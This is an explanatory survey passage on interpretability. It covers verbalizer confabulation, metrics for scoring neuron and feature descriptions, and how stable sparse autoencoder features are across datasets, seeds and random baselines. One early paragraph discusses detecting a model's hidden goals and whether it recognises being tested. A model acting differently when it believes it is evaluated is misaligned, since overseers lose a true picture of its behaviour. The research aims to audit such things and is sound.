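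Changing the reward can reduce confabulation. Lek and colleagues show that the usual reward gives no credit for some true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The statement "it is horizontal" rules out the last two, but the first two point in opposite directions and average to zero. Any single guess of length 1 has an expected squared error of 2 with or without the statement, so making the statement does not increase the verbalizer's reward.

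Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the text together with a noisy copy of the activation, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either (1, 0) or (0, 1), the word "horizontal" is now enough to tell which. Compared with the usual reward, the share of claims that the passage contradicted or didn't support fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, so most claims still had no support. The texts were about as useful for prediction as those produced with the usual reward.

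A text could describe the passage correctly and still be wrong about the network. Šekrst and Geld imagine a text claiming that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The list of words may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news would not improve the reconstruction score, and replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, might not lower the score much.

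Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their tests of confabulation covered only claims about the passage, and they advise checking claims about the model's reasoning independently. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest for the hidden beliefs and goals that the method is supposed to reveal. In the work on test awareness, when the researchers made the evaluations more realistic, the verbalizer's texts tended to mention tests less often. This would be expected if the model believed that it was being tested, but also if the activation represented only how artificial the prompt looked.

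## Scoring how well a description predicts activations

A description such as "this unit responds to pets" predicts which inputs will activate the unit, so an analyst can score it by comparing those predictions with the unit's real activations. Researchers have used many different scores, often without justifying their choice. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) showed that evaluations from 19 earlier studies all follow one pattern, and tested which scores can detect a bad description.

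### Two lists and a metric

Scoring a description uses two lists, each with one entry per input. The first contains the unit's activations a₁, …, aₙ. The second contains concept labels c₁, …, cₙ, where cᵢ is 1 if input i shows the concept and 0 otherwise. A metric turns the two lists into one number.

In Network Dissection, the concept labels come from people who marked concepts pixel by pixel. OpenAI's simulation method uses GPT-4's predicted activations as the labels. Whatever the source of the labels, the analyst should score the description on different inputs from those used to produce it.

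Some metrics need a yes-or-no answer for the unit as well, so the analyst counts only activations above a threshold, such as the top 5%. If A is the set of inputs that activate the unit and C is the set that shows the concept, then

recall = |A ∩ C| / |A|

precision = |A ∩ C| / |C|

IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|

F1 = 2|A ∩ C| / (|A| + |C|)

These definitions treat the unit's activations as the ground truth and the description as a prediction of them. Recall is the share of active inputs that show the concept, and precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that activate the unit. For probes, the concept labels were the ground truth, so the two definitions were swapped. Papers on descriptions use both conventions.

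Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the metrics with six pictures (a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets. The first three pictures activate the unit.

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

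"Animal" has perfect recall because every picture that activates the unit shows an animal. "Dog" and "cat" have perfect precision because every picture of a dog or cat activates it. Only "pet" has an IoU of 1. F1 gives the same ranking as IoU, since F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU).

In general, a description that is too narrow has low recall, and one that is too broad has low precision.

### Deleting and adding labels

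A good metric should give a lower score when a correct description becomes too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They took units with a correct or best available concept and changed the labels at random:

- **Missing labels:** each positive label has a 50% chance of becoming 0, so the concept covers about half as many inputs.
- **Extra labels:** random negative labels become 1 until the concept covers about twice as many inputs.

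They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by more than that for over 90% of units in both checks, on real units from image and language models and on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. The table gives the results on real units for 11 of the 18 metrics.

| Metric | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passed |
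|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| AUROC, with the labels predicting activity | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUROC, with activations predicting the labels | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Correlation on top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
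| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |

The area under the precision-recall curve combines precision and recall over all possible thresholds. None of the seven metrics outside the table clearly passed, though two had inconclusive results.

Most failures occur because units are rarely active and concepts are rarely present. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 inputs and its description matches exactly those 100. If we add 100 false positive labels, half of the description's positive labels are wrong. Its IoU falls from 1 to 0.5 and its correlation from 1 to 0.71. But its accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9% and its AUROC by only 0.0005, because the unit and the description are still both negative on nearly all inputs. On units active on more than 10% of inputs, the extra labels noticeably lowered every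 metric except recall.

A metric can pass both checks and still be unreliable in some cases. Cosine similarity passes, but adding a constant to a unit's activations can change which description scores highest. If the pet unit had the value 11 on pets and 10 on the other animals, "pet" would have a cosine of 0.74 and "animal" 0.999. Correlation subtracts the average first, so the correlation for "pet" would still be 1.

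Another comparison used units with known meanings, such as the neurons for a classifier's output classes. Oikarinen and colleagues paired each unit with correct and incorrect descriptions and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the incorrect ones, with 1 being perfect. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by cosine similarity (0.87), the area under the precision-recall curve (0.84) and IoU (0.81). Recall reached only 0.67. Units in hidden layers may behave differently, so this ranking is less certain than the sanity-check results.

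### Why top examples are not enough

In many studies, people see a unit's highest-activating inputs and judge whether the description fits them. This measures only recall, because the raters never see an input that shows the concept without activating the unit. They would accept "animal" as the description of a unit that activates only on pets.

Adding random inputs to the top-activating ones helps little when the concept is rare. In the example with 100 false labels among 100,000 inputs, a sample of 25 random inputs has a 2.5% chance of containing a false label. The other 97.5% of the time, the description would get the same score as the perfect one. Correlation therefore passes both checks on a uniform sample of inputs but fails on a mixture of top and random inputs.

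OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 XL came from such a mixture. Huang and colleagues explain how a wrong description can get a perfect score. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If "2001" appears in 0.1% of passages, the test's five random passages have about a 0.5% chance of including it.

The 300 high-scoring descriptions tested had an average F1 of only 0.56. F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score, so within this group, a higher original score did not indicate a more accurate description. A probe that combined 16 neurons with similar descriptions reached an F1 of 0.73, only slightly better than the 0.69 reached by a probe that combined 16 random neurons.

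The design is still in use. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) checks each description on ten top-activating examples and 15 random ones.

### Generating the test inputs

If a concept is too rare to find in existing data, an image generator can supply examples. *CoSy*, published by Kopf, Bommer and colleagues in 2024, does this for image models:

1. Generate a set of images from the description.
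2. Record the unit's average activation on each of them and on a control set of natural photographs.
3. Compare the two groups of activations.

It uses two metrics for the comparison:

AUROC = share of pairs, one control and one generated image, in which the generated image activates the unit more

MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

If a unit has a mean of 3 on the generated images, a mean of 1 on the controls and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the controls, its MAD is 4.

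Kopf and colleagues checked the method on output neurons with known classes in four image classifiers. The correct class names had average AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, while random ones had 0.44 to 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. They then tested three labelling methods on neurons near the end of six models. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT scored between 0.73 and 0.96, but the test is biased towards it because INVERT uses AUROC to choose among a dataset's existing labels. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65. It often produced descriptions such as "white areas" or "nothing", which are hard to depict with an image generator.

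Like SIEVE, *CoSy* cannot detect a description that is too narrow. For example, if three of 100 control photographs show pets, generated images of dogs, cats and mixed pets would all activate the pet unit more than the other 97 photographs do, so "dog", "cat" and "pet" would all get an AUROC of 0.97. Both of *CoSy*'s metrics fail the missing-labels check for this reason. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing neurons in image models, still uses *CoSy* for evaluation.

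Oikarinen and colleagues recommend combining generated inputs with a second test that can detect narrow descriptions. Huang and colleagues did this by measuring precision on generated text and recall on existing text.

### Affordable human ratings

Calculating a correlation exactly requires a concept label for every input. For the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, paying three raters per image $0.004 per rating would cost $600 for a single description. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) reduced this cost to $0.72 in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*.

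Most of the saving comes from importance sampling, which shows raters the most informative images more often and then corrects for this choice. A correlation is the average of zᵢ over all n inputs, where zᵢ is the product of the standardised activation and the standardised concept label. If the analyst draws m inputs, choosing input i with probability qᵢ each time, the estimate is

r ≈ (1/m) Σ zᵢ / (n qᵢ), summed over the drawn inputs

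Dividing by n qᵢ gives less weight to inputs that are more likely to be sampled. The best qᵢ is proportional to the size of zᵢ. The concept labels are not known in advance, so the researchers estimated them with SigLIP, a model that predicts whether a text fits an image.

Suppose ten of 1,000 images show a lizard, and the analyst wants to estimate this 1% share from 100 draws. With uniform sampling, there is a 37% chance of drawing no lizard at all. If importance sampling instead gives each lizard image a 5% chance per draw, about 50 of the 100 draws will show lizards. Each of these draws counts as 1 / (1,000 × 0.05) = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 100, or 1%, which matches the true share. In the researchers' tests, importance sampling needed about one thirtieth as many ratings as uniform sampling to reach a similar error.

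Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, also got about 13% of their ratings wrong. If 1% of images show a concept, a single "yes" is correct only 6% of the time, because false alarms on the many images without the concept far outnumber correct "yes" ratings on the few with it. Two independent "yes" ratings raise the probability to 31%, and three raise it to 75%. The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine ratings, starting from SigLIP's estimate for each image. This reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of five.

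They tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models, using two raters and 90 images per description. The study cost $720 instead of an estimated $108,000. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. The other three, including two that use large language models, scored about 0.12. Two of the researchers had developed both leading methods. Linear Explanations also came first when the researchers left SigLIP's estimates out of the rating step. They suggest that it did well because it fits a unit's whole range of activations, while most of the others focus on the highest ones. Even the highest average correlation was low, so a single short label left most of these neurons' behaviour unexplained.

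### Scores for language-model features

Most features of a sparse autoencoder are inactive on almost every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) argue that a description should therefore mainly distinguish active from inactive contexts, and that predicting the exact activation strength matters less. They introduced several tests that require less compute than simulation, including detection, the whole-passage test later used on the 2026 neuron descriptions. In another test, fuzzing, a judge model decides whether the correct tokens are marked in a passage. A description that names the right words but not the right contexts can score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

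Using several scores can show what is wrong with a description. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, measure, among other things:

- **Clarity:** whether text written to fit the description activates the unit more than ordinary text does.
- **Responsiveness:** whether ordinary text that shows the concept activates the unit more than text that does not.
- **Purity:** whether the strongest activations occur only on text that shows the concept.

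One feature responded to the phrase "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high, since the phrase contains the word. Clarity was low because sentences written about belts did not reliably activate the feature. Puri and colleagues also examined existing neuron descriptions for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The 10% with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

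A description's score also depends on which passages the analyst happens to choose. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeatedly scored features from two language models, changing one part of the procedure at a time. On the smaller model, the random choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. The top ten features by simulation or detection score on one random set of passages overlapped with the top ten on another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Averages over all features changed much less. Detection was the most stable score overall. Fuzzing was unreliable even when the researchers only reworded the descriptions.

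### Replacing an encoder with descriptions

A stricter test is to use the descriptions in place of a sparse autoencoder's encoder. A language model reads a text and the description of every feature, then predicts each feature's activation. The decoder turns these predictions into an activation vector, and the network runs its remaining layers on that vector. If the descriptions captured everything important, the network's output would be nearly the same as with the original encoder.

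EleutherAI tried this with Gemma 2 9B and an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a given token. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder almost completely destroyed the model's performance. The researchers then had Llama 3.1 8B use the descriptions to judge whether features were active. It correctly identified 42% of the active features and about 90% of the inactive ones.

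If the model recognises 90% of the inactive features, the remaining 10% produce about 13,000 false alarms per token. The next table shows how many of the flagged features would really be active if the model still found 42% of the 50 active ones, or 21.

| Inactive features recognised | False alarms | Correctly flagged | Share of flagged features that are active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13,095 | 21 | 0.2% |
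| 99% | 1,310 | 21 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 131 | 21 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 13 | 21 | 62% |

A judge that recognised 95% of inactive features, in line with the detection accuracy of the 2026 neuron descriptions, would still wrongly mark about 6,500 as active. Detection tests can hide this problem if they use similar numbers of active and inactive passages. A judge that classifies 90% of each kind correctly would score 90% on such a test, whether the feature is active on half of all tokens or on one in 10,000.

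A stricter threshold did not solve the problem. When EleutherAI counted only predictions the model made with more than 99.9% confidence, about 170 features per token remained, and these hardly ever included an active one. The model also predicted the strength of active features poorly, with correlations of about 0.2 between predicted and actual values. Missing some active features did less harm, since using only the strongest 20% of them kept the model's predictions fairly close to those with the full autoencoder.

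*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) carried out the full replacement in one layer of a much smaller model, Pythia 160M. It used a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts an MLP's output from its input. The transcoder had 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. Using the descriptions, Llama 3 8B correctly identified only about 80% of the inactive features, so it wrongly marked roughly 6,500 features as active on each token. With these predictions, Pythia performed as if it had barely been trained.

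The researchers then rescaled the predictions so that each feature was active about as often as it should be. This removed many false alarms but also many correct predictions. The model's loss was about the same as when they replaced the MLP's output with zeros, so the descriptions added almost nothing. Paulo and Belrose suggest comparing very similar features when writing descriptions, so that each description includes the details that distinguish its feature.

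## Repeating the analysis with other data, seeds and random baselines

A description that predicts a unit's activations well may still reflect the analyst's choices more than the network. Repeating the analysis with a single change can test this. If a neuron's label changes with the reference data, the label partly describes the data. If a dictionary trained from different random starting values contains different features, those features partly depend on the training run. If random directions or an untrained network score just as well, the score is not evidence that the network learned the concept described. Control tasks provide a similar check for probes.

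### The same neurons labelled with two datasets

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained the same network twice, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images), both from the Broden dataset. The network was a ResNet18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

Network Dissection labelled 123 neurons that passed its 0.04 cut-off on both collections. About half of these neurons received very different labels between the two collections (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix).

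| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | IoU on ADE20k | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Plant | Potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 318 | Computer | TV | 0.079 | 0.251 |
| 239 | Pool table | Horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | Tent | Bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

Some of these labels were weak to begin with. "Tent" barely passes the cut-off, so slightly different images could have produced another label.

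A neuron might also respond to both pool tables and horses, while each collection shows only one of these responses. The researchers found that only 7 of the 69 neurons had an IoU above 0.04 for both labels. But IoU depends on how common a concept is. Suppose a neuron is active on half of all pool-table pixels and half of all horse pixels, and a collection has 1,000 pool-table pixels and 20 horse pixels. The neuron then has 510 active pixels. Its IoU is 500 / 1,010, or about 0.50, for "pool table", and 10 / 520, or about 0.02, for "horse". The check could therefore have missed some neurons that respond to both concepts.

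Concepts differ in frequency between the two collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's. The scenes also differ, as in bedroom pictures, where Pascal's tend to show a person or animal on a bed and ADE20k's show the whole room.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also computed concept activation vectors for 32 concepts on each collection. The vectors separated images with and without the concept well, with an average AUROC above 0.85. But a concept's two vectors, one from each collection, had an average cosine of only 0.078. For "rock", the AUROCs were 0.93 and 0.83 and the cosine was −0.02. Random directions in a layer of this size (512 neurons) typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors were nearly unrelated.

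Two vectors with a low cosine can still detect the same thing. If two neurons both have the value 1 when a picture shows a rock and 0 otherwise, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both detect rocks perfectly, although their cosine is 0. Using each vector to classify the other collection's images would be a more direct test. Still, an analyst who uses such a vector to compute a TCAV score or steer the network cannot assume that it is the only direction for the concept.

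Explanations of whole classes also changed. The researchers fitted a simple model that predicts the network's answer from the concepts in a picture. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

The researchers measured how well each collection suited the network by retraining the network's final layer to reproduce its original answers. The retrained layer gave the original answer on 75.7% of ADE20k's images and 63.7% of Pascal's. It could use all the network's features, so an explanation limited to labelled concepts would probably do worse. An analyst can use this test to choose between collections before labelling any neurons. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend data that resemble the network's training data, though few such collections have concept labels.

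### Concepts that are harder to learn than classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the bathtub and then uses it to recognise the room. That is less plausible if bathtubs are harder to recognise than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues used normalised average precision to compare how hard the two are to recognise. This measure combines precision and recall and corrects for how common each category is.

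The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. On a bird dataset, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, but the five main concepts in its explanation scored lower: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%). All ten scene classes the researchers examined had at least one main concept that was harder to learn than the class itself.

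This comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage. A full network learned the scene classes from a large dataset, whereas the researchers fitted only a linear classifier for each concept, sometimes with little more than ten positive examples. Low scores may partly reflect this shortage of labels. They are still a reason to doubt an explanation that depends on the concept "bathtub", though they do not prove that the network lacks it.

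### One neuron with a different theme in each text collection

Labels based on the highest-activating inputs can also change with the data. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, stored one vector per sentence from BERT's last layer and looked at the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from each of three datasets would suggest a clear but different label. Those from the question site Quora were questions about the meanings of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels described characters taking objects out of pockets and bags.

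To test how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were highly activating or random. Both judges found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets that highly activated a neuron, and in 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. They also found one in 27 of 33 sets that highly activated a random direction, so a clear pattern did not distinguish a neuron from a random direction. Across four text collections, the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

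Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons:

- **Separate regions:** each text collection occupies its own part of BERT's activation space, and a linear classifier can tell the collections apart with high accuracy.
- **Local clusters:** similar sentences have similar vectors, so the sentences furthest along any direction often come from one cluster and share a theme.
- **Human error:** people find patterns too readily. The number of patterns per set ranged from 0.56 for one judge to 1.6 for another.

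Suppose a neuron's value is the first of two coordinates. Questions about songs lie at (3, 5) and other questions at (1, 4). Wikipedia sentences about dated events lie at (3, −5) and other Wikipedia sentences at (1, −4). The questions with the highest values are all about songs, and the Wikipedia sentences with the highest values are all about dated events. But the neuron's value is 3 for both groups, so it doesn't distinguish songs from dated events.

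BERT may still have consistent directions, because some neurons are related to particular words across all four collections, even if their top sentences suggest something else. The researchers divided each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation and counted how often common words appeared in each band. For about 1.6% of the pairs of neuron and word, the word became steadily more common or steadily less common from band to band in all four collections. If the order of the bands were random, this would happen for about one pair in 100 million.

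### Dictionaries trained from other seeds

A seed sets the random starting values of a training run. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order and changing only the seed. Each dictionary had about 32,000 features.

The features have no fixed order, so the researchers paired each feature with one in the other dictionary, using an algorithm that maximizes the average cosine similarity. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

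Only 42% of the features were shared between dictionaries. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per dictionary, 30% were shared. When the researchers trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's features still appeared in none of the others.

Shared features had better descriptions on average, but some unshared ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a cosine similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss interpretable features that another run finds.

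Autoencoders with a ReLU and an L1 penalty had more overlap in their features than TopK ones. Larger dictionaries and more active features per input reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space" rather than a complete list of the features the model uses.

### A reply based on shared subspaces

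A feature can be missing from another dictionary even though the two dictionaries cover the same part of the activation space. Suppose the first dictionary contains the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the second contains

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)

Both sets consist of three perpendicular directions that span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no features count as shared at a threshold of 0.7.

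Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, argue that much of the variation between seeds is of this kind. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For every feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7:

reappearance rate = number of other dictionaries with a match / 95

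The average rate was about 75%. Many features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few were in between. The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the models and dictionary sizes differed and only the decoder directions had to match for the 75%.

The researchers called a feature stable if its rate was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. They then removed features of each kind, taking out four times as many unstable ones because those are active less often. Removing the stable features still did much more harm to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Unstable features also tended to respond to simpler things. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

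These findings make the instability less worrying for explaining most of what a layer does, but not for finding a rare and dangerous behaviour.

The evidence for shared subspaces is mixed. The unstable features' directions filled the equivalent of about 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable features. Spaces of that size overlap substantially by chance, since a random direction has, on average, 60% of its squared length inside any fixed space with 60% of the dimensions. In a second, more convincing experiment, a classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their directions in one dictionary did almost equally well on dictionaries from other seeds.

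Gerasimov and colleagues also combined features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 with the highest reappearance rates and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. But in a further training experiment, some features moved towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction and are not just noise.

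### How training data affect reproducibility

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether training on more data makes features more reproducible. They trained dictionaries on activations from 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million. One design, BatchTopK, keeps the highest scores across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features varies by input. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means the encoder and decoder pairings agree, and "shared" also requires cosines above 0.7.

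| Tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

With 25 million tokens, reconstruction was very close to the reference, but only 17% of the BatchTopK features were shared. Automatic interpretability scores did not rise consistently with the amount of data. Neither reconstruction nor interpretability scores can therefore show when a dictionary's features have stabilized.

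Having the same partner is weak evidence of a match. One feature for words about medicine had a partner that responded to mathematical expressions and code. In two of the three pairs the paper describes, the partners had the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance and suggests that the runs started from the same random directions. If so, some of the agreement comes from the shared start, and runs with different seeds might agree less.

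Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, as a dataset grows, the features learned from a fixed fraction of it will come to match those learned from all of it if four conditions hold. Both runs must optimise the same objective, the samples must represent the full distribution increasingly well, training must approach an optimal solution, and all optimal solutions must contain the same features. The last condition can fail because different sets of concepts can explain the same activations equally well, as Squires and Ravikumar showed.

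### Tying features to data points

An ordinary autoencoder can place its directions anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict them to weighted averages of real activation vectors. There are too many vectors to use them all, so the researchers group them into 32,000 clusters and use the cluster centres, with a small correction:

D = WC + Λ

Each row of D is a feature's direction, and each row of C is a cluster centre. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to 1. The correction Λ is limited in size. With centres (2, 0) and (0, 2), weights of 0.25 and 0.75 give the direction (0.5, 1.5). Without a correction, no weights could give (1, −1), because that point does not lie between the centres.

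One measure of stability is the average cosine similarity between the entries of two dictionaries under the best one-to-one pairing. For the image model DINOv2, the average was 0.927 for archetypal dictionaries and 0.542 for TopK dictionaries. Both kinds explained about 89% of the variance.

High stability does not show that the features are right. A method that always returned the same 2,000 random directions would have a stability of 1. In the published pseudocode, every direction starts at a cluster centre. If all the runs used the same centres, that alone would raise the stability score.

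In a separate test with known objects, Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of collages, with four objects per collage drawn from a list of 9 to 20, and passed them through image models. They then measured how accurately the best single feature indicated whether an object was present. Accuracy was 94 to 96% for archetypal dictionaries with the correction and 81 to 83% for TopK dictionaries. Always answering "absent" would be 56 to 80% accurate, depending on the length of the list, so the archetypal dictionaries' advantage is larger than it looks.

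### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation vector. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and number of active features, and counted a true direction as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

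When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (which trains nested dictionaries) recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%.

The autoencoders recovered mainly the most common features, which helps explain how they could reconstruct so much of their input while finding so few of the features. With the feature frequencies the researchers used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Explained variance is therefore a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has recovered the rare features.

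When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only 3, although it explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it strictly limits the number of active latents for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. TopK also performed best on another artificial benchmark, in which features were correlated.

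For real activations, nobody knows the true features, so the researchers compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' directions are random and never change, but the encoder learns when to activate them.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's directions are random and never change, but training sets the activation thresholds and the decoder's directions.

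The table gives results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Probing measures how well a single feature predicts a concept. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
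| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On automatic interpretability, the trained dictionary scored 0.90 and the best partly random one scored 0.87. Guessing would score 0.5, so the trained dictionary beat guessing by 0.40 and the partly random one beat it by 0.37. Reporting only the 0.90 would mislead readers about how much the trained directions contributed.

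TopK succeeded on artificial data, but on real activations its partly random versions were again competitive with the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's better recovery on the artificial data resulted from the simplified test.

No single baseline matched trained dictionaries on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder did well on editing but less well on probing, and the frozen decoder did the reverse. Across three layers of two models, trained dictionaries had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better probing in 21 and better editing in 20. With only three seeds each, the remaining comparisons do not show that the baselines were equally good.

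The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Suppose a feature's random starting direction r is perpendicular to a concept's direction f. Training can move the feature to 0.8r + 0.6f, which keeps the required minimum cosine of 0.8 with r and has a cosine of 0.6 with the concept. Random directions in a layer with 2,304 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the feature would have learned a great deal about the concept. Raising the minimum to 0.95 limits the cosine with the concept to 0.31 in this example. This change lowered explained variance from 0.79 to 0.69, but the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

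The baselines with a frozen or soft-frozen decoder still have fully trained encoders. The encoder determines when a feature activates, which is what interpretability scores measure, so high scores for these baselines are not very surprising. The frozen-encoder baseline is stricter, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They argue that a new design would provide stronger evidence of real features if it clearly outperformed all three baselines.

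### Networks with random weights

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* randomised the network instead of the dictionary, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the original. A second did the same but kept the original word vectors, and a third used the models' weights from before training. As a control, the paper gave a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so a repeated word had a different vector each time.

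A TopK dictionary was trained for each network, and Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each dictionary. In the larger models, fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks were similar. Scores for the noise control were close to chance.

A random network gives the word "Monday" a consistent vector, and its layers preserve much of this information. A dictionary can then learn a feature that activates only on "Monday". The description "the word Monday" would be correct and get a high score, but the feature would not reflect anything learned in training.

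The researchers could still separate the networks by measuring how many different tokens activated a feature. If pₜ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t, its entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that activates only on "Monday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that activates equally on eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained networks, the average entropy rose in later layers. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy therefore revealed a difference that did not show up in the interpretability scores. This does not prove that the trained networks' features are abstract, since a feature that activates equally on eight unrelated tokens would also have 3 bits.

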